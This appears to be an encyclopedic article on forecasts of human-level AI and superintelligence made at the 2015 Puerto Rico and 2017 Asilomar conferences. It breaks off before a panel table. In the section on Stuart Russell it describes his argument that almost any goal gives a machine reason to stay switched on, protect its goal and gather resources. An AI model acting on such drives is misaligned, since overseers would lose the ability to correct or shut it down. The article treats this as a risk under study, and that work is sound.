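# Forecasts of superintelligence at the 2015 Puerto Rico and 2017 Asilomar AI conferences

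## The two conferences and the records they left

In January 2015 and January 2017, the Future of Life Institute (FLI), a nonprofit founded in 2014, invited artificial intelligence (AI) researchers, company leaders and scholars from other fields to spend several days discussing the future of AI. The first meeting was in San Juan, Puerto Rico, and the second at Asilomar, a conference centre on the central coast of California. The guests discussed jobs, law and weapons, as well as when machines would match the human mind and whether they would then go far beyond it. They gave their views in prepared talks, panel discussions, informal polls and the 23 Asilomar AI principles, a text they approved together. The polls and some of the talks gave dates for human-level AI, but the principles did not.

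### The organizer and its aims

FLI began with a public discussion at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) on 24 May 2014. Max Tegmark, an MIT physicist and co-founder of the institute, announced it in *FLI launch event @ MIT* (2014) as a conversation about the benefits and risks of new technologies, from synthetic biology to AI. Jaan Tallinn, another co-founder and a founding engineer of Skype, was the speaker on long-term AI.

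Until then, most AI researchers had treated the long-term questions as remote. In 2008 and 2009 the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), the field's main professional body, ran a panel on them that met at Asilomar. According to The New Yorker's *The Philosopher of Doomsday* (2015), the researchers there mostly doubted that machine intelligence could escape its makers' control, and thought they should focus on near-term concerns instead. Bart Selman, a Cornell computer scientist who helped organize the panel, remembered the mood as "it's not going to happen".

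By 2015 Selman sat on FLI's scientific organizing committee. In *Intelligence Explosion*, his slides for Puerto Rico, he reported a change of sentiment among "a good fraction" of AI researchers, mainly because machine perception had finally started to work. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who attended the meeting, directed the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER), a Cambridge institute that studies threats to human survival. In *The Future of Artificial Intelligence* (2015), he also pointed to sudden gains in image and speech recognition, but he still put human-level AI at least decades away, and possibly centuries, citing "most experts and surveys".

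The organizers of the 2015 conference wrote in *AI safety conference in Puerto Rico* (2015), from the Future of Life Institute (FLI), that they wanted to identify research directions that would increase the benefits of AI and avoid its pitfalls. The meeting led to an open letter and a list of research priorities. Elon Musk, the head of Tesla and SpaceX, then gave $10 million for research grants, which FLI administered. *The Future of AI* (2016), a conference notice from the American Association for the Advancement of Science, lists economic impact, philosophical and ethical questions, and safety technology as topics the grants covered.

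The grant recipients met first at Asilomar in 2017, for a workshop on 4 and 5 January. The conference proper ran from a reception on the evening of the 5th to lunch on the 8th. The organizers' purpose this time, according to the Future of Life Institute's *A Principled AI Discussion in Asilomar* (2017), was to discern the AI community's shared vision for AI, "should it exist". Before the AAAI panel, biologists had met at Asilomar in 1975 to discuss the hazards of recombinant DNA. Metz's New York Times article *Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk and the Feud Over Killer Robots* (2018) draws a parallel between the 1975 and 2017 meetings.

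### Who came

The organizers call their conferences "invite-only" on the Future of Life Institute's *Asilomar AI Principles* page. For Puerto Rico, the institute's *The Future of AI* (2015), a booklet of participants' biographies, has entries for 77 people, and the caption to the group photograph has 79 names. Together they list 84 different people. Many were professors of machine learning, economics, law or philosophy, and others were company founders, investors and a few graduate students. Tegmark told The New Yorker, "These are not people who are usually in the same room," and said someone had advised him to put Valium in the drinks. Eleven of the 77 people in the booklet worked at Google or at DeepMind, the London AI company that Google had bought a year earlier.

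Asilomar was about twice the size of Puerto Rico. IIIM's *Tech Leaders establish 23 Principles for ensuring Beneficial A.I* (2017), a news item from an Icelandic research institute whose director attended, gives 150 participants. Conn (2017), in *Beneficial AI 2017*, FLI's own page on the conference, lists 156 people, including some who are not in the photograph, but omits Demis Hassabis, the head of DeepMind, who gave a talk. The guests were also more varied. The list includes the psychologist Daniel Kahneman, the philosopher David Chalmers, the Google co-founder Larry Page, the director of the American Civil Liberties Union and the actor Joseph Gordon-Levitt. In Slate Star Codex's *Notes From The Asilomar Conference On Beneficial AI* (2017), the blogger says he tried to decline because he knew nothing about AI, but the organizers told him that they wanted people from diverse fields. In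 an interview with Conn (2017), *Patrick Lin Interview*, the philosopher Patrick Lin said this diversity made the conference far different from other AI conferences he had been to.

According to Slate Star Codex, most attendees were American or European, and they realized during the meeting that they lacked comparable contacts among Chinese and Russian AI researchers. Of the 84 people on record for Puerto Rico, 48 also came to Asilomar, so the 2017 meeting is not an independent sample of opinion.

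The hosts were not neutral about the subject either. The Future of Life Institute wrote in *Will Artificial Intelligence Bring Us Utopia or Dystopia?* that growing concern about AI safety had led it to hold the Puerto Rico conference. Tallinn, a co-founder of both CSER and FLI, helped fund both meetings and spoke at them. Musk spoke in 2015, funded the grants, then co-sponsored the 2017 conference and sat on its best-known panel. The Future of Humanity Institute (2015), an Oxford centre under the philosopher Nick Bostrom, credits one of its staff as an organizer of the 2015 meeting and an author of the meeting's technical agenda. All three CSER founders gave talks or joined panels at Asilomar, according to the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk's *CSER at the Asilomar Beneficial AI 2017 Conference* (2017).

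The guests at both conferences were a chosen group. At least 18 of the 77 people with biographies in the 2015 booklet, nearly a quarter, belonged to FLI, CSER, the Future of Humanity Institute or the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian group that works on the safety of advanced AI. These organizations exist wholly or partly because their members take very powerful AI seriously. FLI also invited people who disagreed, and Slate Star Codex reported many public sceptics of superintelligence among the prominent researchers at Asilomar.

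### The terms

Speakers at both meetings used the same few terms, but not always in the same sense. Human-level AI is AI that can do roughly what a human mind can do. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can handle the full range of intellectual tasks, unlike a program that only plays chess or recognizes faces. People treated the two as nearly the same thing. On a single day of the Asilomar programme, the organizers wrote "human-level AI", "human level general AI" and "human-level AGI". Each speaker could decide how much a machine must do to qualify. Tegmark's definition of intelligence, quoted in sive.rs' notes on his book *Life 3.0*, is the "ability to accomplish complex goals", which sets no threshold.

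Superintelligence is AI that greatly outperforms the best humans in nearly every intellectual field. Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* did much to popularize the word. Brundage (2015), reviewing the book in the journal *Futures*, judged it much clearer and more rigorous than earlier writing on long-term AI risk.

An intelligence explosion is one way to get from human-level AI to superintelligence. The statistician Jack Good proposed it in the 1960s. Designing AI is itself an intellectual task, so a machine that does it better than people can design a better machine, which can design a better one again, and ability rises rapidly. The New Yorker described the doubts about this argument at the AAAI panel: intelligence might have an upper limit, better software might not help much without slow learning from experience, and a program that rewrites itself at a basic level might break.

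Takeoff is the passage from human-level AI to superintelligence by any route, and people call it fast or slow depending on how long it takes. Bostrom has argued for a fast takeoff without assuming a self-improving machine. He told The New Yorker that the brains of a "village idiot" and a genius are almost identical, so the last step up to genius may be small compared with the work of reaching the village idiot's level. Progress may therefore not look alarming until just before the end.

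These distinctions matter for reading any forecast from the two meetings, because a date for superintelligence is a date for human-level AI plus the length of the takeoff. Someone who expects human-level AI in 2045 and a takeoff of two years expects superintelligence in 2047, while a colleague who agrees on 2045 but expects a takeoff of a century expects superintelligence in 2145.

### How the programmes divided the question

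Both programmes had a morning session on whether, when and how people would build human-level AI, and an afternoon session the same day on what would follow. The 2015 organizers made this division explicit by deferring until four o'clock all questions about what would happen next, whether machines would have goals, and ethics. The possible means to be discussed that morning were engineering, "whole brain emulation" (copying a brain in software) or something else.

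| Session | Speakers | Panel | Released by FLI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 January 2015, morning: "Creating human-level AI: how and when?" | Demis Hassabis, Dileep George, Tom Mitchell | Included Joscha Bach, Francesca Rossi, Richard Mallah, Richard Sutton | Slides from George and Mitchell |
| 4 January 2015, afternoon: "Intelligence explosion: science or fiction?" | Nick Bostrom, Bart Selman, Jaan Tallinn, Elon Musk | Included Shane Legg, Murray Shanahan, Vernor Vinge, Eliezer Yudkowsky | Slides from Bostrom, Selman and Tallinn |
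| 7 January 2017, morning: "Creating human-level AI" | Demis Hassabis, Ray Kurzweil, Yann LeCun | Eight people | Video of the talks and the panel; slides from LeCun |
| 7 January 2017, afternoon: "Superintelligence: Science or fiction?" | Shane Legg, Nick Bostrom, Jaan Tallinn | Nine people on likely outcomes; six on research | Video of both panels; video and slides of Bostrom's and Tallinn's talks |

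Sutton, a specialist in reinforcement learning (training by reward), had also given a review talk on the "how and when" question on the first full day in Puerto Rico. His slides include a dated forecast.

The division kept the discussions manageable but left a gap for anyone looking for forecasts of superintelligence. The morning sessions went only as far as human-level AI. In the afternoon sessions, participants mostly assumed some event and discussed its results. The 2015 programme lists the question "If an intelligence explosion happens, then what are likely outcomes?", and the 2017 programme starts from the assumption that someone has built human-level general AI. No main session was devoted to the length of the takeoff, which connects the two topics, but the 2017 workshop had a panel on it titled "Recursive self-improvement: fast takeoff, slow takeoff or no takeoff?" Its seven panelists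 included Selman, the forecasting researcher Katja Grace and the computer scientist Toby Walsh. The workshop also had a panel on whether anyone would ever build human-level AI and one on prediction in general.

### Confidentiality and what survives

FLI admitted no press to the Puerto Rico meeting and applied what it called Chatham House Rules. Under the usual Chatham House Rule, people may use what they hear but may not attribute it to anyone by name. FLI's version was stricter: nobody would share a talk or a statement without the speaker's permission. The organizers did not make the conference public until it was over, according to *Slides online from The Future of AI*, a post on the web forum LessWrong. These measures were meant to encourage candour. The AAAI panel had worried about raising unfounded alarm, so a researcher might well have wanted that protection before naming a year for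 superintelligence.

At Asilomar the confidentiality understanding was called "FrieNDA", a pun on "friend" and "NDA" (non-disclosure agreement). FLI again posted slides and videos only with each speaker's approval, though Conn expected nearly everything to be posted. The blog Slate Star Codex explained that the policy discouraged reporting who said what, so it gave general impressions and did not name even the professor who had moderated its author's table.

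The surviving record is uneven. For 2015, it includes the full programme, the biographies and the slides from 13 of the 17 talks. FLI lists no slides for Musk, Hassabis or the lawyers Ryan Calo and David Vladeck, and no recording of any talk or panel. Hassabis, who headed the company most openly trying to build general AI, spoke in the session on "how and when", but FLI's programme page has no record of what he said. Where slides do survive, they may show a date without the qualifications the speaker added aloud.

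Asilomar is much better documented, because most of the main talks and panels are on video. The nine-person superintelligence panel, which Tegmark moderated, also appears as *Superintelligence* (2017) on the website of one of its members, the writer Sam Harris. The programme has neither slides nor a separate video for the talk that afternoon by Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind. FLI released many speakers' slides for the workshop but lists no recordings of the panels, so the one discussion devoted to the speed of takeoff is missing from the published record.

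FLI published a median forecast of 2045 for human-level AI from the 2015 poll. Futurism's *What is AI?* reprinted FLI's looser statement that most AI researchers at Puerto Rico guessed a date before 2060. The conference page doesn't include the questionnaire or the number of people who answered. The Asilomar principles survive in full, along with FLI's interviews with signatories about particular principles. Attendees also shared their recollections in their own blogs, institute newsletters and interviews with journalists.

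## Talks and panels on when human-level AI would be built

Five speakers left slides on how to create human-level AI, three at Puerto Rico and two at Asilomar. Richard Sutton and Dileep George assigned probabilities to dates. Tom Mitchell, Yann LeCun and Yoshua Bengio described what machines still lacked but gave no year. Demis Hassabis spoke at both meetings but left no slides. Ray Kurzweil, who spoke at Asilomar, had already predicted 2029.

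### Sutton's distribution

Sutton, a computer scientist at the University of Alberta, gave his review talk, *Creating Human-level AI*, on 3 January 2015. He asked whether human-level AI is possible, whether people will build it, when, and how. He took his definition of intelligence from John McCarthy, one of the founders of the field: "the computational part of the ability to achieve goals in the world". Intelligence in this sense comes in degrees, but Sutton was forecasting a fairly definite event, the point at which people would understand the principles of intelligence well enough to design beings as intelligent as themselves. His criterion requires understanding as well as performance, so a machine that matched people at every task might not qualify if its makers had little idea why it did.

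Sutton answered the first question with a plain "Yes". He argued that human-level AI is possible because, if people are biological machines, scientists will eventually reverse-engineer them. Engineers could then improve on the design, because they have materials that evolution lacked, can try things much faster, and can make large jumps, whereas evolution gets stuck at designs that no small change improves. The argument depends on the premise that people are biological machines. Even if that premise is true, the argument doesn't indicate the century, since "eventually" has no date.

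Sutton's answer to whether human-level AI will be built was "Very probably, say 90%". He named one exception, that humanity might destroy itself first. Otherwise he expected economic incentives to push towards human-level and then superhuman AI in many small steps. He doubted that anyone could forbid or control the process, because the value is too great and too many independent actors are involved.

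He warned that no one knows when human-level AI will be built, then gave his educated guess of a 25% chance by 2030, a 50% chance by 2040 and a 10% chance of never. The remaining 40% falls at unspecified dates after 2040.

Sutton's percentages include the possibility that human-level AI never comes. Many forecasters answer a different question, namely when it will come if it comes at all. To convert his figures to that form, one leaves out "never" and divides the rest by 0.9:

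| | By 2030 | 2030 to 2040 | After 2040 | Never |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sutton's figures | 25% | 25% | 40% | 10% |
| Leaving out "never" | 28% | 28% | 44% | – |

If "never" is excluded, Sutton's chance of human-level AI by 2040 rises from 50% to 56%, and his median moves from 2040 to about 2038. The new median is the year in which his original probability reaches 45%, half of the remaining 90%. The 2038 figure assumes that his probability rises in a straight line from 25% in 2030 to 50% in 2040, or 2.5 percentage points a year, but any other curve through those two points would also put the median in the 2030s. The shift is small because he gave "never" only 10%. For someone with the same figures for 2030 and 2040 who gave "never" 40%, the median would move from 2040 to 2032. Both of Sutton's medians are a little earlier than 2045, the median from FLI's poll at the same meeting.

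Sutton showed no calculation behind the percentages, but the next slide has a chart by the roboticist Hans Moravec. It shows the computing power that $1,000 buys doubling every 18 months, which Sutton called "the computational megatrend". At that rate, the same money would buy about 1,000 times as much computing in 2030 as in 2015, and about 100,000 times as much in 2040.

Two years later, according to Synced's *Interview with Dr.Richard Sutton*, Sutton said that people had long expected enough computing power for "strong AI", roughly human-level AI, by 2030. He thought researchers might have the algorithms by then too, but that the smartest of them might need another ten years to catch up with the hardware. That gives 2030 if the algorithms arrive on time and 2040 if they lag, which may explain why he had marked those two years in Puerto Rico.

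Sutton also had a reason for giving hardware so much weight. His slides describe how general methods that used a lot of computation succeeded in chess, Go, language processing and object recognition, where researchers had believed that human ideas were the key. Chess and Go programs relied on large-scale search, while language and vision systems learned from large amounts of data. Sutton concluded that leaving the details to computation and data works better in the long run, even though building in human knowledge is more appealing at first. If he is right, cheaper computing brings human-level AI closer almost by itself.

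The four examples are all narrow tasks in which researchers can easily tell success from failure, and Sutton saw the difficulty in going further. He told Synced that a Go program has the rules built in and can always compute the result of a move, but a machine is not given the rules of ordinary life and has to learn the consequences of its actions, including many that it never carries through. He gave the example of a person who walks into a room, sees a bottle of water and never picks it up, yet knows roughly what would happen if they did. Researchers call this "off-policy" learning. In 2015 Sutton had listed finding an efficient way to do it as the key technical problem in his plan for creating AI.

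### The Go projection

One of Sutton's charts plots the strength of the best Go programs against time. The programs had improved steadily since about 2005, when programmers adopted Monte Carlo tree search, a method that judges a move by sampling many continuations of the game. Sutton extended the line and projected that a computer would be world champion in 2025. DeepMind's AlphaGo beat the champion Lee Sedol in 2016. It then beat the top-ranked player, Ke Jie, 3–0 in May 2017, according to *Learning from first principles*, the NIPS abstract of a lecture by Hassabis.

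Sutton's projection looked only ten years ahead and was about eight years too late. DeepMind had combined tree search with deep learning, training on human games and eventually on games that the program played against itself. Sutton's chart already had one bend, where tree search replaced the older methods, and his straight line assumed that there would not be another. In the same slides, he described how deep learning had taken over speech and object recognition in the previous two or three years, so he knew of a method that might cause another bend.

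It would be a mistake to move Sutton's dates for human-level AI earlier by the same proportion. Go has a single ranking scale for plotting a program's progress, but general intelligence had no such scale, so he had no comparable trend to extrapolate. A new method that speeds up progress in one game may also do little elsewhere. The missed Go forecast does show that a careful extrapolation by a leading expert can badly underestimate the speed of progress.

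### The other speakers in Puerto Rico

Dileep George, of the AI company Vicarious, spoke the next morning. His talk, *Working towards human-level intelligence*, divided the brain into an old part and a new one. In his account, the old brain links a stimulus to a response, and dinosaurs did well with little else. George thought that many modern learning methods still worked this way. They needed enormous numbers of examples and produced black boxes with little capacity for imagination or planning. He said that the new brain, the neocortex, builds a model of the world using built-in assumptions that are general enough to serve sight, hearing and touch, yet specific enough to make learning fast.

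As evidence, George cited his company's program for reading CAPTCHAs, the distorted letters that websites use to block bots. The program needed fewer than 1,000 training examples in total. He listed the remaining research questions, including understanding scenes, combining perception with movement, learning concepts and understanding language.

He answered the question "Will we solve the fundamental research problems in N years?" for three time ranges. He wrote "No way" for five years or less, saw a small possibility for five to ten years, and put the chance above 50% for ten to twenty years. The last range runs from 2025 to 2035, counting from January 2015.

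George was predicting when research problems would be solved, and a working machine would come later. This could explain why his forecast looks more optimistic than Sutton's, which gives only about 37% by 2035 if interpolated linearly. If engineers needed five more years after a breakthrough in 2035, they would finish in 2040, Sutton's median. George was also describing his own company's line of research, which he had every reason to believe in. He ended with reasons to doubt an uncontrolled intelligence explosion, mainly that even a superhuman AI would have to wait for new data from the world.

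Tom Mitchell, a machine-learning professor at Carnegie Mellon University, spoke in the same session on "how and when" but answered only the "how". In *Raising a Computer*, he argued that nobody will really understand intelligence without raising machines over years, as one raises a child, on varied experience and in planned stages. He had been trying this since January 2010 with NELL, the Never-Ending Language Learner, a program that read the web around the clock and was meant to get better at reading each day. By the time of the conference, it had gathered 90 million candidate beliefs. It had also learned rules for inferring facts it had not yet read, such as the rule that an athlete who plays for a team probably plays that team's sport.

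Mitchell acknowledged that NELL did not deeply understand individual sentences, had no grasp of time, set itself no goals, could not judge its own skills and had no body. He illustrated the first limitation with the sentences "Mary caught the butterfly with the net" and "Mary caught the butterfly with the spots". The grammar is the same, but a reader knows that the net belongs to Mary and the spots to the butterfly. A machine needs knowledge of the world to tell them apart, and Mitchell proposed that it gain this knowledge by reading. He called this a path towards "disruptive AI progress" but did not say how many years it would take.

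Hassabis also spoke that morning, but only his statements elsewhere show when he expected human-level AI. According to the Royal Television Society's *Will smart machines out-create us?*, he said in a 2015 public lecture that human-level general AI was "many decades away" and that the debate about it should start anyway. The Future of Life Institute reported that, at a New York University symposium in January 2016, he hoped for major progress within decades and defined human-level AI as one system, or set of systems, able to do all the different things humans can do, "better". This standard is higher than Sutton's, which requires only equality with humans, and that may explain part of the difference in their dates.

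At the same symposium, Murray Shanahan, a professor at Imperial College London who had been a panelist in Puerto Rico, described two common mistakes. One is to think that human-level AI is a couple of years away, and the other is to think that it will never come or is too distant to consider. Tegmark, who wrote the institute's report, thought this captured the consensus. That leaves a very wide range, which includes the views of Sutton, George and Hassabis.

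### Kurzweil's date and the hardware argument

Kurzweil, an inventor and author who was then leading a language research team at Google, spoke between Hassabis and LeCun at Asilomar on the morning of 7 January 2017. At about the same time, in an interview for Worth's *The Evolution Revolution*, he predicted that computers would understand language at human levels in 2029. He treats language as a proxy for human intelligence in general because, in his view, it requires the full range of that intelligence. He holds that a machine could not pass a valid Turing test, in which a judge tries to tell it from a person by conversation, using only language-processing tricks.

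Kurzweil bases his forecast on a long trend in computing. In *Touching the future*, Kurzweil (2017) recalled that he came across exponential growth in 1981, while studying technology trends to time his own projects. He had shared the common view that nobody can predict the future, but studying the trends changed his mind. He calls the general principle the law of accelerating returns, which holds that information technology improves exponentially because each generation of tools helps people build the next. Thompson (2017) began his WIRED interview, *Ray Kurzweil on Turing tests, brain extenders, and artificial intelligence ethics*, by asking Kurzweil to explain this law.

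To get from a hardware trend to a year, a forecaster also has to estimate how much computing the brain does and assume that the software will be ready when the hardware is. In IEEE Spectrum's *Human-Level AI Is Right Around the Corner*, Bostrom put the brain's cortex at perhaps 10^16 or 10^18 operations per second. These estimates differ by a factor of 100, an improvement that takes hardware about ten years at one doubling every 18 months. Someone who knew the trend perfectly would therefore still be unsure by a decade about when a given budget would buy as much computing as a brain does. Bostrom considered the algorithms harder to predict than the hardware. He found human-level AI within "a small number of decades" credible, with great uncertainty in both directions.

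Kurzweil predicted a single year for human-level AI, without a range. Sutton used the same kind of chart and gave a 25% chance that it would be built by 2030. They agreed on the price of computing, but Sutton allowed at least ten extra years for researchers to find the algorithms, a delay that Kurzweil's date does not include.

### What LeCun and Bengio thought was missing

LeCun, who led AI research at Facebook, spoke last before the panel. In *A Path to AI* (LeCun, 2017), he argued that machines lacked common sense and could acquire it only by observing how the world works. One of his examples was the sentence "The trophy doesn't fit in the suitcase because it's too large". A reader knows at once that "it" means the trophy, and that "it" would mean the suitcase if "large" were changed to "small". To understand such a sentence, called a Winograd schema, a reader has to fill in something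 it leaves out. LeCun took common sense to be this ability to fill in blanks, whether in a text, an image or the future.

He supported this with a piece of arithmetic from Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks. The brain has about 10^14 synapses, the connections that learning adjusts, and a person lives for about 10^9 seconds. Dividing one by the other leaves 10^5 connections to settle for every second of life. LeCun then compared how much information different kinds of training provide:

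- Reinforcement learning, with its occasional rewards, provides a few bits per trial.
- Supervised learning, in which people label the examples, provides between 10 and 10,000 bits.
- Predictive learning, in which the machine guesses one part of its input from another, such as the next frames of a video, provides millions of bits, though unreliable ones.

Only prediction supplies as much information as Hinton's figure requires. The argument is weaker if genes determine many of the connections before birth, since fewer would then have to be learned from experience.

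LeCun also explained that prediction was hard because the future is uncertain. A machine that simply minimizes its error will predict the average of all plausible futures, which in a video is a blur. He thought generative adversarial networks, in which one network produces candidates and another learns to distinguish them from real data, were extremely promising. He wrote "we are far from a complete solution" about his group's results in predicting video, and he did not estimate when there would be one.

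Bengio, who headed a machine-learning institute in Montreal, had discussed similar topics the day before. *Creating Human-Level AI* (Bengio, 2017) gives his assessment under the heading "Still Far Away". All the industrial successes so far, he wrote, depended on purely supervised learning, and the trained networks relied on superficial clues. A network might label a picture as containing an animal because it had detected greenery in the background. Like LeCun, he listed unsupervised learning, prediction and common sense among the missing abilities. He added the discovery of underlying causes, planning over very different lengths of time and real understanding of language. He also listed enough computing power for models large enough to hold human-level knowledge, which was the only item that a hardware trend could deliver.

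In the same talk, Bengio listed "attention", a technique that lets a network give some parts of its input more weight than others, as recent progress, but he did not offer a date for human-level AI. Later in 2017, Google researchers built the transformer, the design behind later large language models, around attention.

### The panels at Asilomar

After the talks, Hassabis, LeCun and Bengio joined Oren Etzioni of the Allen Institute for AI, Anca Dragan of Berkeley, Tom Gruber of Apple, Guru Banavar of IBM and Jürgen Schmidhuber of the Swiss AI Lab on stage. The organizers had asked when human-level AI would be built and which key obstacles remained. Conn's conference page does not attribute a date to any of the eight, so only the video can show who named a year and who declined. LeCun's and Bengio's slides do show which abilities they thought AI lacked at the time.

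Four of the eight had already discussed related questions publicly at a deep-learning workshop in 2015. Cho (2015) reported in *Brief Summary of the Panel Discussion at DL Workshop @ICML 2015* that Bengio and Hassabis still considered algorithmic breakthroughs important. Schmidhuber expected the code for truly working AI agents to be so short and simple that high-school students would eventually play with it. LeCun warned that hype was dangerous and blamed it partly on academics who deceive themselves. That worry gives a researcher a reason to list obstacles on stage and keep any estimate of the date private.

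The workshop had held its own panel on the question three days earlier. Conn lists the panelists as Tom Dietterich, Manuela Veloso, Bart Selman and Schmidhuber. The title, "Will we ever build human-level AI?", left even the possibility open, a question Sutton had answered with one word. According to the Future of Life Institute, two of the four had given their views at the New York symposium a year before. Dietterich, then president of the AAAI, spoke at length about the remaining obstacles. Selman said that a good number of AI researchers could imagine systems covering "let's say 90% of human intelligence within a few decades". These positions are compatible, because most of the obstacles may lie in the last 10%.

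### What the speakers said later

Kurzweil has not changed his forecast. In a talk transcribed in LifeArchitect's *Ray Kurzweil*, a collection of his statements from 2022 to 2025, he said that artificial general intelligence would be here by 2029. Other people's forecasts moved towards his, which is to his credit. His consistency is harder to interpret, since a forecaster may keep the same date because it rests on a sound trend or because he doesn't take new evidence into account.

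In 2015 Hassabis said human-level AI was many decades away. In April 2025 TIME's *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis on AI in the Military* described him as one of many researchers who believed it would perhaps arrive within the decade. At most one of these forecasts can be about right, although he was among the best-informed people in the field both times.

Bengio, who had earlier given no date, later offered a range. The explainer *When do experts think human-level AI will be created?* quotes his 2023 estimate for superhuman intelligence, a 95% confidence interval of 5 to 20 years, or roughly 2028 to 2043. He debated the subject with Andrew Ng, another Asilomar panelist, at the World Economic Forum in Davos in January 2025. Digital Watch's *The Dawn of Artificial General Intelligence?* (2025) reported that both men thought AI could surpass human intelligence but disagreed about how far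 and how soon.

LeCun and Sutton have argued mainly about how to reach human-level AI. In talks and interviews in 2025 and 2026, LeCun said large language models are useful for writing code and finding information but do not lead to human-level intelligence, because they cannot predict the consequences of actions. He had identified the same gap at Asilomar, before such models existed in their present form.

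Sutton was already hedging the early end of his range in 2016, when he wrote in the abstract of a lecture at the University of British Columbia that artificial superintelligences were not imminent but might well arrive "within our lifetimes". Nine years later, in *Richard Sutton*, Patel asked him about language models, and Sutton replied that they imitate people and lack both goals and the ability to learn from experience. Patel pointed out that such models had reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad. Sutton answered that mathematics is closer to planning by computation, whereas a machine has to learn about the physical world by acting in it. He said that understanding a squirrel would get someone almost all the way to understanding human intelligence. On this view, rapid progress in language models need not bring the event he was forecasting any closer, although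 it has made Hassabis's forecast decades earlier.

### How much one expert's forecast can show

Other people can test the reasons given for a prepared forecast. They can check whether computing became cheaper at the rate on Sutton's chart, or ask why Kurzweil allowed no time for algorithms to catch up. A list of obstacles can be checked too, but well-informed people can disagree about whether an obstacle has been overcome. In 2017 LeCun called for machines with world models. In 2025 Patel told Sutton that language models contain the best world models anyone has built, and Sutton denied that they contain any. In his view, they predict what a person would say rather than what will happen.

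Sutton's probabilities are clearer than a phrase such as "many decades", but a single event cannot show whether they were right. One common score for a forecast is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. Lower scores are better. If human-level AI has not arrived by 2030, Sutton's 25% scores 0.06 and a forecast of 60% scores 0.36. If it has arrived, the scores are 0.56 and 0.16. These scores show which forecast was closer, but not whether 25% was the right degree of confidence. Judging that would take many forecasts by Sutton, and the only other dated one in his slides, on Go, has no probability attached. His 10% for "never" cannot be tested, because human-level AI could always arrive in a later year.

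Independent specialists could do little to fill the gap. In a 2016 review of forecasts of human-level AI, Open Philanthropy described the field as small and relied heavily on the work of Katja Grace and Paul Christiano, who attended both conferences. Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker, later co-sponsored Asilomar.

Sutton, the most explicit forecaster at either meeting, also gave no date for superintelligence. His slides include a timeline of life on Earth, from the first replicating molecules through language and farming to computers. Its last entry lists artificial intelligence and superintelligence together, with a question mark instead of a date.

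## The panels on superintelligence

The morning sessions ended with machines reaching the human level, and the afternoon sessions started from there. FLI called its 2015 session "Intelligence explosion: science or fiction?" In 2017 it kept the subtitle but replaced "Intelligence explosion" with "Superintelligence". This made the question easier to agree on, because a person can doubt an intelligence explosion and still expect superintelligence by a slower route.

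### The 2015 session

Bostrom, Selman, Tallinn and Musk gave the talks in Puerto Rico. The Future of Life Institute had asked what the likely outcomes of an intelligence explosion were, how to improve the chances of a good outcome, and whether people could contain a superintelligent machine. It also asked whether "friendly AI", roughly AI whose goals suit human welfare, was possible, feasible and likely. It did not ask in what year superintelligence might arrive.

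Tegmark, who moderated, named the eight people on stage in the epilogue of his 2017 book *Life 3.0*. They were Musk, Bostrom, Selman, Legg, Shanahan, Richard Mallah, Eliezer Yudkowsky of MIRI, and Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and novelist who popularized the idea of a technological "singularity". Tegmark kept to the Chatham House Rule and attributed no forecast to any of them. He wrote only that there had been talk of serious risks, and that he then handed Musk the microphone so Musk could announce his donation.

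A predicted date for superintelligence would have done little to help Tegmark, who wanted to shift the conversation "from worrying to working", from quarrels about how worried to be to agreement on research that could start at once. He thought journalists had an incentive to play up divisions instead. Musk had recently spoken at MIT for an hour about space exploration, and most of the press reported only his answer to a student that with AI "we are summoning the demon".

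### Russell's case for starting early

Stuart Russell, a Berkeley computer scientist and co-author of the standard AI textbook, had spoken the day before about what success in AI would mean. His surviving slides, *The Long-Term Future of (Artificial) Intelligence*, borrow their central question from David Lodge's novel *Small World*, in which the hero asks a panel of literary theorists what would follow if they were right. None of them seems to have thought about it. Russell suspected that AI researchers would be no better at answering "What if you succeed?"

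Russell's own answer began with Good's intelligence explosion. He wrote that success would be the biggest event in human history and that it was important that it not be the last. He thought a machine could be dangerous without malice if it made decisions competently in pursuit of something slightly different from what people want. If its designers leave some human value out of its goal, the best plan for reaching the goal will often push that value to an extreme. Almost any goal also gives a machine reason to stay switched on, to keep its goal unchanged and to acquire money and computers.

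Russell warned against expecting superintelligence either too soon or too late. He listed "It's right around the corner" as a misconception and noted that few AI researchers believed superintelligence was imminent. He also rejected a 2014 claim in the Harvard Business Review that machines would have a higher IQ than 90% of Americans by 2025. He argued that machines don't have an IQ and would advance in several narrow areas before reaching general intelligence.

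He warned against the opposite error with an example from physics. On 11 September 1933 Ernest Rutherford dismissed getting power from atoms as "moonshine". The next day Leo Szilard thought of the neutron chain reaction, which makes atomic power possible. The story shows how quickly a new idea can undermine an expert's "never", but putting the idea into practice took much longer. Szilard had to wait until 1939 for the experiment that convinced him, and the first reactor ran in December 1942, nine years after the idea. It is also a single case, which people remember because the sceptic was wrong.

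Russell showed one time range on screen, in an imagined email from a superior alien civilization announcing that it would arrive in 30 to 50 years. Humanity replies with an out-of-office message. Counted from January 2015, the range would be 2045 to 2065. Russell was illustrating complacency, though, not making a forecast as Sutton did with his percentages.

Russell's argument for action doesn't depend on a date, only on a real chance of superintelligence in the medium term and a long period of preparation. He thought preparation would take long because researchers need time to agree on standards, governments need still more to set up global regulation, and commercial and military momentum will only grow. Harris made a related argument at Asilomar, which Big Think quotes from the video. He argued that people who find 50 or 100 years consoling assume they know how long it takes to build superintelligence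 safely. If superintelligence is 50 years away and the safety work takes 60, that work should have started ten years ago.

Russell proposed research on machines that learn what people value by observing how they behave. He pointed out that much less intelligent systems, such as household robots, will need this too. If so, the research will be useful even if superintelligence never comes. This partly answers the objection that nobody can do useful safety work on a machine whose design is unknown. It doesn't address problems that only a superintelligent machine would pose, such as how to verify the design of a system that thinks further ahead than its examiners.

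### Nine people at Asilomar

On 7 January 2017, Tegmark put a series of short questions to nine people on stage. Seven of them had attended the Puerto Rico conference, and four of those seven had spoken in its session on the intelligence explosion. The fullest written account of their answers is Marketing AI Institute's *What Elon Musk, Nick Bostrom and Demis Hassabis Think*, an article for business readers. Tegmark asked whether superintelligence would actually happen and offered the choices "yes", "no" and "it's complicated".

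The table combines the short answers with longer remarks from the same discussion. A dash means the written accounts of the video give no individual answer.

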